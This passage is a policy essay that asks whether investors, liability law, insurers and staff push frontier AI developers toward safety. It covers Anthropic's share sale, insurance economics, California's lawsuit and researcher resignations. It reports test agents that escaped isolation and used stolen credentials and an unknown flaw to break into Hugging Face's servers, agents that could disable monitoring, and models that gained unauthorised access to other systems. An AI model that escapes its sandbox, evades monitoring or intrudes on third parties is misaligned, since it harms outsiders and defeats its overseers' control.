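The Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure meant to protect its mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company. One of its five seats is vacant, and the four members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance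 body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Investors are used to having little say. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures from Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. Before the filing, analysts at PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private companies, gave governance the widest range of any item on their Anthropic scorecard because they did not know whether the founders would keep control or the Trust would keep its status. They worried about how this uncertainty would affect the price.

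Shareholders' lack of power may be good for safety. Investors who want Anthropic to skip a test and launch sooner can't outvote the founders any more than investors who want more caution can. The founders and trustees can therefore follow their own views, and if they want to be cautious, stock market pressure can't vote them down. But Anthropic still has to fund its computing commitments, and if it wants to sell more shares, it will have to please people who have no vote.

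### How buyers responded

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale, and the shares opened at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Demand was strong among large investors, and Anthropic allocated up to a fifth of the shares to individuals (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the sale price, on a day when the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows over worries about AI's prospects (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

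Investors bought Anthropic shares at $83 despite 93 pages of warnings. That doesn't prove they ignored the warnings, which may have lowered the price. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had seemed safer.

A more basic reason not to expect a discount for the worst risk is that human extinction would make other investments worthless too. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the pricing question in its title before the filing appeared. Suppose an Anthropic share and a government bond will each be worth $100 in ten years if humanity survives, and there is a 10% chance that it won't. The risk lowers the expected value of both to $90, so an investor who believes in the danger has no financial reason to prefer the bond. Selling the share would protect the investor only if it made the catastrophe less likely, and one investor's sale almost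 certainly wouldn't.

Smaller disasters should affect a developer's share price. If a model enabled an attack that killed a hundred people, Anthropic might lose customers and face huge claims while the rest of the economy carried on, and its shares would fall relative to others. But shareholders can lose no more than they paid, so the share price reflects only the harm the company could pay for.

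Investors have barely had a chance to punish a frontier developer in this way. Anthropic has been listed only since November, and for Google, Microsoft and Meta, frontier models are one business among several. Private valuations offer an indirect test. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, traces how Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in steps while its value rose. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after a revision replaced numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

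The timing doesn't show that investors asked for any of these changes. Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, which alone could explain the rising valuation. But the timing does suggest that a weaker safety policy and a poor grade were not enough to deter investors from backing a company growing that fast.

### Do the warnings bind the company?

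An investor who loses money can sue if the company misstated or left out something important, and a company that disclosed the risk in advance has a strong defence. The company therefore has good reason to list every risk its lawyers can think of, but listing a risk does not oblige it to reduce it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic described harms only in terms of what they might cost Anthropic. Anthropic also listed its own public statements about AI's dangers as a risk, because opponents could use them against it in court.

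Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, proposes that companies publish a Public Risk Statement alongside the prospectus, covering risks to people other than investors. It would have to explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The statement would fill a gap that the prospectus leaves by design, since securities law protects people who buy shares, not everyone a model might harm.

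The legal risk does make the warnings more credible. The State of AI, a news site, argued that Anthropic had risked little by talking about extinction, and had even benefited by setting itself apart from rivals, until its officers and directors had to sign a description of the risks. An admission that safeguards may fall behind capabilities is more credible in such a document than in a blog post, but it is only evidence of what the company expects and doesn't commit it to anything.

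The day before trading began, critics published the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the campaign, said it was challenging the company's "safety" branding (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Beff Jezos, a prominent supporter of faster AI development, also signed (Constantin, *'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026), so the signatories can't all have wanted the same thing from the company. The statement had no visible effect on the first day's trading, but it came too late for most investors to act on.

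### Shareholder campaigns

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, went further than any other investor group in opposing the sale. On 21 October it wrote to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, three of the banks handling the sale, asking them to postpone it. On 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. The banks went ahead with the sale nine days later.

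The concerns SOC Investment Group describes in *Artificial Intelligence* are mostly financial. The group acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society, but the risks it wants investors to weigh are heavy spending on data centres, the difficulty of making a profit and poor corporate governance. At the end of November it filed shareholder proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. All four ask the company to disclose what its AI products earn and what they would need to earn to justify the investment, but none asks for safety testing.

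Larger investors have asked for more, but in general terms. In October 2026 a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets set out its expectations of companies on AI, including that they publish policies, have board oversight and show that they follow their policies. Caldecott, who works on a framework to help investors assess AI companies, notes that the coalition took no position on questions that divide investors, such as whether the most capable models should be open. At a large investor conference in Amsterdam that month, Caldecott heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what they should contain. A developer could meet such demands with documents it already publishes.

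Disagreement among investors helps explain why they ask for so little. Caldecott and colleagues sort investors' views into seven types, and only one puts catastrophe and loss of control first. Others worry most about moving too slowly, a rival power gaining a lead, or spending that runs far ahead of returns, which is close to SOC's complaint. Pension funds with these different concerns can all sign a call for board oversight, but they would not all vote to delay a model.

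### OpenAI puts off its listing

OpenAI gave safety as a reason for not going public in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune in September that the company had a lot to do first, including "meeting this moment of what is going to be required for safety and alignment". Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman called this an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that the interview came amid a surge of public fear about AI catastrophe.

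OpenAI already had another reason to wait. In June, more than two months earlier, it was reportedly considering a delay to 2027 to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Altman may have had both reasons, since a frightened market might also pay less. But OpenAI was considering a delay before the fears that Altman cited, so there is only weak evidence that safety caused the decision, and no sign that investors asked for it.

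Anthropic then sold shares during the same wave of public concern and set a record. OpenAI still plans to list in 2027, and Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. As long as demand exceeds supply, an investor who makes safety a condition of buying has little bargaining power, because the developer can sell the shares to someone who sets no such condition.

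## The case that liability and insurance enforce safety

Shareholders lose money over harm to strangers only if somebody makes the developer pay for it. Courts can do that when victims sue for compensation or a state sues on the public's behalf, so a developer has a financial reason to protect people who will never buy anything from it.

Suppose a developer tests its models' hacking skills on computers cut off from the internet. Each year there is a 5% chance that a model gets out and does $100 million of damage to other companies. Better isolation would cost $2 million a year and lower the chance to 1%, which cuts the expected damage from $5 million a year to $1 million. If the developer never has to pay for the damage, the isolation saves it nothing. If courts make it pay in full, the isolation saves it $4 million a year, so even a developer that cares only about profit will buy it.

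Courts don't always make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a company pays no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents in the United States, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In theory, reasonable care means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) explains that in practice courts largely compare a company with its industry's best practices. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI but did not fund this research.

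If courts judge a company's care by comparing it with its peers, safety practices can spread without a statute. Once OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks, a rival without one would have looked more careless in court. But the same comparison protects companies when the whole industry keeps its standards low, and it gives the most careful developer no reason to do more.

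Legal pressure on developers has to come mostly from general liability law, because California's AI statute, SB 53, adds very little. It caps the penalty at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

Liability also gives developers little incentive to do safety research that rivals can copy. A developer that finds a better way to catch a model deceiving its users pays the whole cost of the research, while competitors can read the paper and use the method for free. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants liability at the centre of AI governance, concedes this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

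### When the harm is bigger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, which gives it too little reason to prevent that harm. Even a very large company can be judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough.

Take a firm worth $1 trillion with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. A safety measure that costs $3 billion a year would halve that chance, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points. Its value to each party is that reduction multiplied by what the party stands to lose:

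| Party | Most it can lose | Expected gain from the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $5 billion a year |
| The firm | $1 trillion | $0.5 billion a year |
| An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 million a year |

Suppose a safety measure costs a firm $3 billion a year and prevents $5 billion a year in expected damage. Society would come out $2 billion ahead, but the firm would save only $0.5 billion, because it can lose only a tenth of what society can. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, the firm has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets, as an article in the magazine Noema explains. The article suggests punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. A court could add them after a small accident to charge the firm for the larger one it had risked.

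Insurance can't close a gap this large. An insurer that would save half a million dollars a year from a $3 billion precaution won't insist on it, and can't discount the premium by enough to pay for it. The precaution would be worth its price only if the firm and its insurers together stood to lose $6 trillion. Trout puts the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion.

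Insurers also charge for uncertainty, so proof of safety could be worth more than the table shows. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost 6 to 10% of the policy limit. At 6%, the $1 billion policy would cost $60 million a year, although the expected loss is only $1 million. A developer that convinced its insurer that it had halved the risk might save $30 million, which is only 1% of the measure's cost.

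Insurance could encourage inexpensive safeguards, such as better isolation of test environments, even against disasters too large for it to cover in full. Trout doubts that any company could buy more than $20 billion of cover, but on a policy that size, halving the risk would save the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims, enough to pay for a team of inspectors.

### How cover weakens care, and how insurers restore it

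Insurance can also undo what liability achieves. If the developer in the isolation example buys a policy that pays all $100 million, at a premium that doesn't depend on its precautions, then the $2 million of isolation saves it nothing again. Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurers know this and have several ways to counter it:

- They can price by risk. If the insurer cuts the premium by $4 million for a developer that isolates its tests, the developer has its reason back.
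- They can leave part of every loss with the policyholder, through a deductible.
- They can refuse to sell cover, or sell it only to companies that follow certain safety practices.
- They can inspect. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers power plants' liability to outsiders, employs nuclear engineers, sends them into plants and adjusts premiums to what they find.
- They can refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder broke the terms.
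- They can fund safety research, as car insurers did when they developed crash tests.

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent accidents, even though people buy cover because they fear them. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money from every claim it prevents, and lower risk lets it offer lower prices and win customers. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in an article published by the Cato Institute, add that government regulators usually know no more than anyone else about the companies they oversee and aren't paid for results.

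Insurance also makes a developer pay every year for the risk of a rare disaster. A manager who expects to leave in three years can ignore a 0.1% risk, but not the higher premium it causes this year.

There is some evidence that liability and insurance improve safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer. Trout adds that workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly liable and their insurers had sent in safety engineers. Machinery also improved in those years, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to insurers.

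The case for insurance depends on liability, because a company doesn't need to insure against damages it will never have to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection to a draft report for California's government that treated insurance as a remedy on its own.

### Trout's test of when insurance reduces harm

Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make it more careless. So Trout looks for reasons why an uninsured company would take too little care, and then asks whether insurers could correct them and would want to.

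He finds little room for improvement in small, frequent accidents that hurt customers, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy, because buyers already punish those. The room is in rare disasters that hurt outsiders, where several things reduce care at the same time:

| What reduces care | How it affects frontier developers | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The race for market share | Preventing a rare disaster wins few customers, so money goes into capabilities | Set the same minimum for all its clients, since it isn't in the race |
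| Research that rivals can copy | Each developer waits for others to pay for it | Fund research for all its clients and gain from fewer claims |
| A shared reputation | One company's accident could turn the public against all of them, but each would rather the others paid to prevent it | Police its clients on behalf of the group |
| Overconfidence | Young companies neglect unlikely disasters, and the boldest developer may be the one that most underestimates them | Estimate rare losses, which is its business, and hold capital against them, which regulators require |

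Whether insurers would do these things depends on who they are and what they cover. They put more effort into safety when they have a few large policies rather than many small ones, and the most when one disaster could bankrupt them. Specialists do better than generalists, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Clear and strict liability also helps, because when blame is easy to dispute, an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for major spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

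Nuclear power is Trout's main example of insurance improving safety, but the Three Mile Island plant already had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers when its reactor failed in 1979. Only after the accident did the operators create a mutual insurer and a body that inspects plants and ranks them against each other. Trout says it is hard to know how many accidents the earlier insurance prevented. He also reports that the industry's self-policing seems to need a standing threat of stricter regulation, so insurance alone doesn't explain its safety record.

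### Can the largest developers pay?

Trout had argued in earlier work that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, was the main problem in AI, and was surprised to conclude otherwise. He asked whether each developer could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on investors' willingness to put in more money. His figures date from 2025, when he valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic raised four times the $20 billion in a single share sale, which strengthens his conclusion for that company.

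Trout's finding covers only sums that insurance could cover. Every developer is judgment-proof against $10 trillion of harm, as in the example above. Trout has shown only that adding $20 billion of insurance wouldn't much change what the largest developers have to lose.

He also claims, partly on the basis of a thought experiment, that the race and overconfidence matter more than judgment-proofness. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and his gut feeling is that they wouldn't. That is plausible, but it is a guess about two people.

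Trout's employer, AIUC, stands to gain if people believe that insurance makes AI safer, but some of his conclusions go against its interests. He sees little case for requiring companies to insure against small and medium-sized accidents, but that is the cover AIUC and its competitors sell. For catastrophes he favours compulsory cover, ideally from a single mutual owned by the developers, which would leave little business for a start-up insurer.

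### What happened with cyber insurance

Other scholars doubt that insurers reduce harm in most markets. Trout discusses Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz's objection that an insurer may not profit from making a client safer, because a rival can then offer that client a lower price. Trout writes that, to sceptics, much of what insurers do only mitigates a problem that insurance created.

Schwarcz has since applied the argument to AI with Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) looks at what happened after 2002, when California began requiring companies to tell people about thefts of their personal data. Victims sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the insurance market grow, hoping insurers would promote good computer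 security the way fire insurers promote sprinklers.

The cyber insurance market grew, but in Schwarcz and Wolff's account it did little to improve security. Insurers rarely examined a client's systems, partly because clients and brokers preferred a quick process and could go to another insurer. They sent questionnaires instead, and a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Most insurers set premiums by the client's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same.

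Insurers also had trouble learning from their own claims. After a breach, the lawyers they supplied sometimes avoided putting the findings in writing so that plaintiffs couldn't obtain them. This reduced the client's liability but made the next breach harder to prevent. Insurers were unprepared when ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still for insurers. Companies have little reason to report their failures, experts don't agree on which safeguards work, and a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. They conclude that only rules imposed before harm occurs will substantially change how companies test and protect their models.

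Trout replies that cyber insurers have started to improve. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity beyond a password. Tech Policy Press likewise credits nervous insurers with making that control standard. Trout also argues that crude pricing does some good because a premium that rises with a company's size makes expansion more expensive. But such a premium gives a developer no reason to choose a safe model over a dangerous one.

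The dispute is about whether an outsider can measure a developer's risk at a reasonable cost. Trout notes that testers can attack a live AI system far more cheaply than they could stress a nuclear plant. An insurer could check some practices, such as how well a developer protects its model weights or isolates its tests, much as cyber insurers check for multi-factor authentication. It would have much more trouble finding out whether a model conceals its aims, since Anthropic itself warns that its ability to measure alignment may decline. So insurance could plausibly improve a developer's security but have little effect on its alignment work.

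### The market in 2026

Most insurers that changed their AI cover in 2026 were narrowing it. The data company Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for insurance policies, offers three endorsements that exclude generative AI from general liability cover:

- One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- Another excludes only personal and advertising injury.
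- The last excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) had seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. She said nobody would know how widely insurers applied them until policies came up for renewal. By September, state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

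Refusing cover can make companies safer if the insurer says what they would have to do to get it. But these exclusions apply to generative AI whichever model a business uses, so a bakery whose chatbot defames a rival has no cover even if it chose the most careful developer on the market. The bakery might then ask the developer to promise to pay for such losses, which would give the developer some incentive to make its model safer, but a small customer has little power to insist.

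Specialist insurers, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and AIUC, have begun to fill the gap. AIUC pairs its insurance with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. A young company can use a certificate and proof of insurance to reassure business customers who can't judge its technology themselves. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compare the idea to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded AIUC and have ties to AI safety. Dattani sits on METR's board, and Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety.

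AIUC-1, like the questionnaires that buyers send their suppliers, is likely to protect customers more than third parties, because companies seek the certificate to make sales.

Frontier developers hold ordinary business insurance. Trout lists policies for lawsuits over faulty technology, for injury and property damage, and for cyber incidents. In 2025 brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright claims. But few policies mentioned AI, and Trout thinks the policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also capped the payout per claim.

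The biggest technology companies can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent and so provides no outside check. But Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced. According to Nolan, Anthropic told buyers of its shares that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe.

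A developer without catastrophe insurance at least can't become careless because of it. But an insurer that excludes a disaster has no reason to inspect for it. Insurance is therefore a poor explanation for why frontier developers began testing their models for knowledge of weapons. The direct fear of lawsuits is a better one, and a case in California will show how much a developer has to fear.

### California sues OpenAI

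In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. The models escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company, according to KQED. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing.

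State officials reacted quickly. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have broken state and federal law (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Bonta relies on two bodies of law that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a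 community shares. He argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety and endangered them by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

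The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents mentioned in the complaint as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted one violation by both for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion.

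Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and a court order making it change them. The order could matter more than the money because it would bind OpenAI even when the potential damages are more than it could pay. It would also apply to a company's tests of unreleased models, which customers never see.

The case may also discourage openness. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investors about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the public about only 27. Punishing OpenAI for that difference would encourage developers to tell the public what they tell investors. But Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission that its agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could conclude that it is safer not to publish such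 findings, or not to look for them. Cyber insurers' lawyers reasoned in much the same way after data breaches.

It is too early to say whether the suit has changed anyone's conduct. On 26 August, nearly three months before Bonta sued, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. By then it had received the letter from the 15 attorneys general and Alabama had announced its subpoena, so fear of liability may have contributed. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's servers, so it would have had other reasons to make these changes, including embarrassment and the need to keep its own systems secure.

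Other developers have reason to watch the case, since Anthropic has told investors that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. If the court accepts Bonta's nuisance argument, rivals with similar incidents could be sued too, and OpenAI's point that every major lab has this problem would not protect them.

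## The case that founders and scarce staff insist on safety

Customers, investors and insurers mostly know only what a developer chooses to tell them about its models. Founders and researchers see the test results themselves, and some of them went into AI because they thought it was dangerous. A founder who believes this may build precautions into the company even if the market doesn't reward them. Researchers who share this belief can pressure an employer that doesn't, because they are hard to replace.

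### What founders believed before they had companies

In October 2013 Dario Amodei debated how to prevent an AI catastrophe with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the danger, and others. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) uses the 62-page record of the discussion to answer people who think AI companies warn of extinction to promote their products or to get smaller rivals banned, since Amodei was giving the same warning before he had a product or a rival.

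By 2017 Amodei was working mainly on safety at OpenAI, in a team of two. He feared that companies would race each other and neglect safety. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI could build a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Amodei's safety faction usually lost to Brockman's business faction. Amodei and other OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework from a frontier developer.

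This history is good evidence that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that their beliefs shaped the company. But it comes largely from one side, since Hedley was Amodei's hire and Alexander shares Amodei's concerns. It also doesn't show that founders who fear AI will be cautious, because someone who expects a catastrophe may slow down or may hurry to build powerful AI before a more careless company does. Anthropic's co-founders still control the company and still warn of catastrophe, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause.

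In mid-2023, OpenAI's leaders also made a promise they seem not to have kept, pledging a fifth of the company's computing power to a "superalignment" team meant to prevent AI from disempowering humanity. The New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1 to 2%, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the month its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

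### Why scarcity gives researchers a say

Suppose a careless developer offers a researcher $3 million a year, and she would accept $2.5 million from a company that tests its models properly. The careful company saves $500,000 a year on her salary. If 100 of its researchers would accept the same pay cut, it saves $50 million a year, which more than covers a testing programme that costs $30 million. Economists call this pay gap a compensating differential. Employers have to pay more for jobs with features people dislike, and can pay less for jobs with features people value.

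Careful developers lose this saving on pay if there are enough researchers who don't care how their employer behaves. Suppose 500 people can do the work and 100 of them do care. As long as all the developers together need no more than 400 researchers, a careless developer can hire from the other 400 and pay nothing extra. If they need more than 400, at least one developer has to satisfy some of the researchers who care.

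Researchers who want more caution can quit or stay and object, but neither puts much pressure on a developer that can quickly replace them with people who won't object. The pressure also depends on what they work on. Losing a researcher who makes models more capable may delay the next product, while customers may not notice the loss of one who studies whether models deceive people. The people most likely to quit over safety may therefore be the ones a developer can most easily do without.

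Developers also pay staff partly in shares, which gives employees a financial reason to want fast growth and makes leaving expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a clause that would have stopped him from criticising the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million. A researcher's stated motives are more believable when he risks a loss like that than when he leaves for a better-paid job.

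The clearest show of staff power in the industry came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he was reinstated, and he was back within five days. The episode showed that a developer can't easily resist its staff when nearly all of them want the same thing. But their demand had little to do with safety, and it strengthened the chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him.

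### What surveys and personal accounts can show

The best survey figures cover what researchers believe. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. But most respondents were academics, and they gave up nothing by saying that safety deserves more attention. The survey doesn't show how many would take lower pay to work for a more careful company.

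There seem to be no public figures on how many people join or leave frontier developers because of safety. Overall retention rates wouldn't show this, because people may also stay for interesting work or rising share prices. Counts of resignations vary. Fortune (2026) counted at least five prominent resignations or group statements over safety since 2023, including Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, while Alexander says dozens of people have left to raise the alarm.

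The rest of the evidence is personal accounts. Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to State of AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, where he had investigated AI risk, to help design Claude's character. These accounts suggest that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit, but people who publish their reasons for changing jobs are unusual.

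A developer's reputation for safety can also differ from its conduct. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI once attracted talent with its non-profit structure and that Anthropic now does so by saying things that appeal to people worried about AI. If he is right, a developer can get much of the recruiting benefit without changing what it does. Staff would eventually notice, though; Coxon stayed at Anthropic for less than a year.

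### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He said Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he gave up his equity to leave. He told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also urged other staff to rethink their work.

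Anthropic had not officially responded by the next day, but two of its senior safety researchers had already publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, which many headlines left out.

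About a week after the resignation, Amodei published an essay that called for slower AI development and committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In late October, Anthropic's prospectus still included the commitment to host outside evaluators.

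This is the closest any of the autumn's departures came to a change in practice, but Coxon may not have caused it. Amodei's essay was long and extended to arms-control treaties, so he had probably started it earlier. Other possible causes were Anthropic's upcoming share sale and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Their employers could hardly dismiss them all, but signing a request to the government didn't commit any company to do anything.

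If Coxon did influence Anthropic, he probably did so through publicity. Anthropic could replace one pretraining researcher, but a story about its staff's fears in the weeks before it sold shares was much harder to handle.

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he said the company moved from launch to launch too fast to be careful. He called its culture broken and wanted AI developers to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

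Robinson objected mainly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). This criticism is harder for a company to answer than a complaint about a missing test, because he objects to the method of fixing each problem as it appears.

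OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, but it promised nothing specific. By 29 September, before Robinson's essay appeared, it had decided to scrap a model called Astra 6.1, which was a bigger sacrifice than writing a policy. The essay can't have been the reason for that decision. Robinson may have pressed for more caution while he still worked there, but outsiders can't tell whether that made a difference.

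### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

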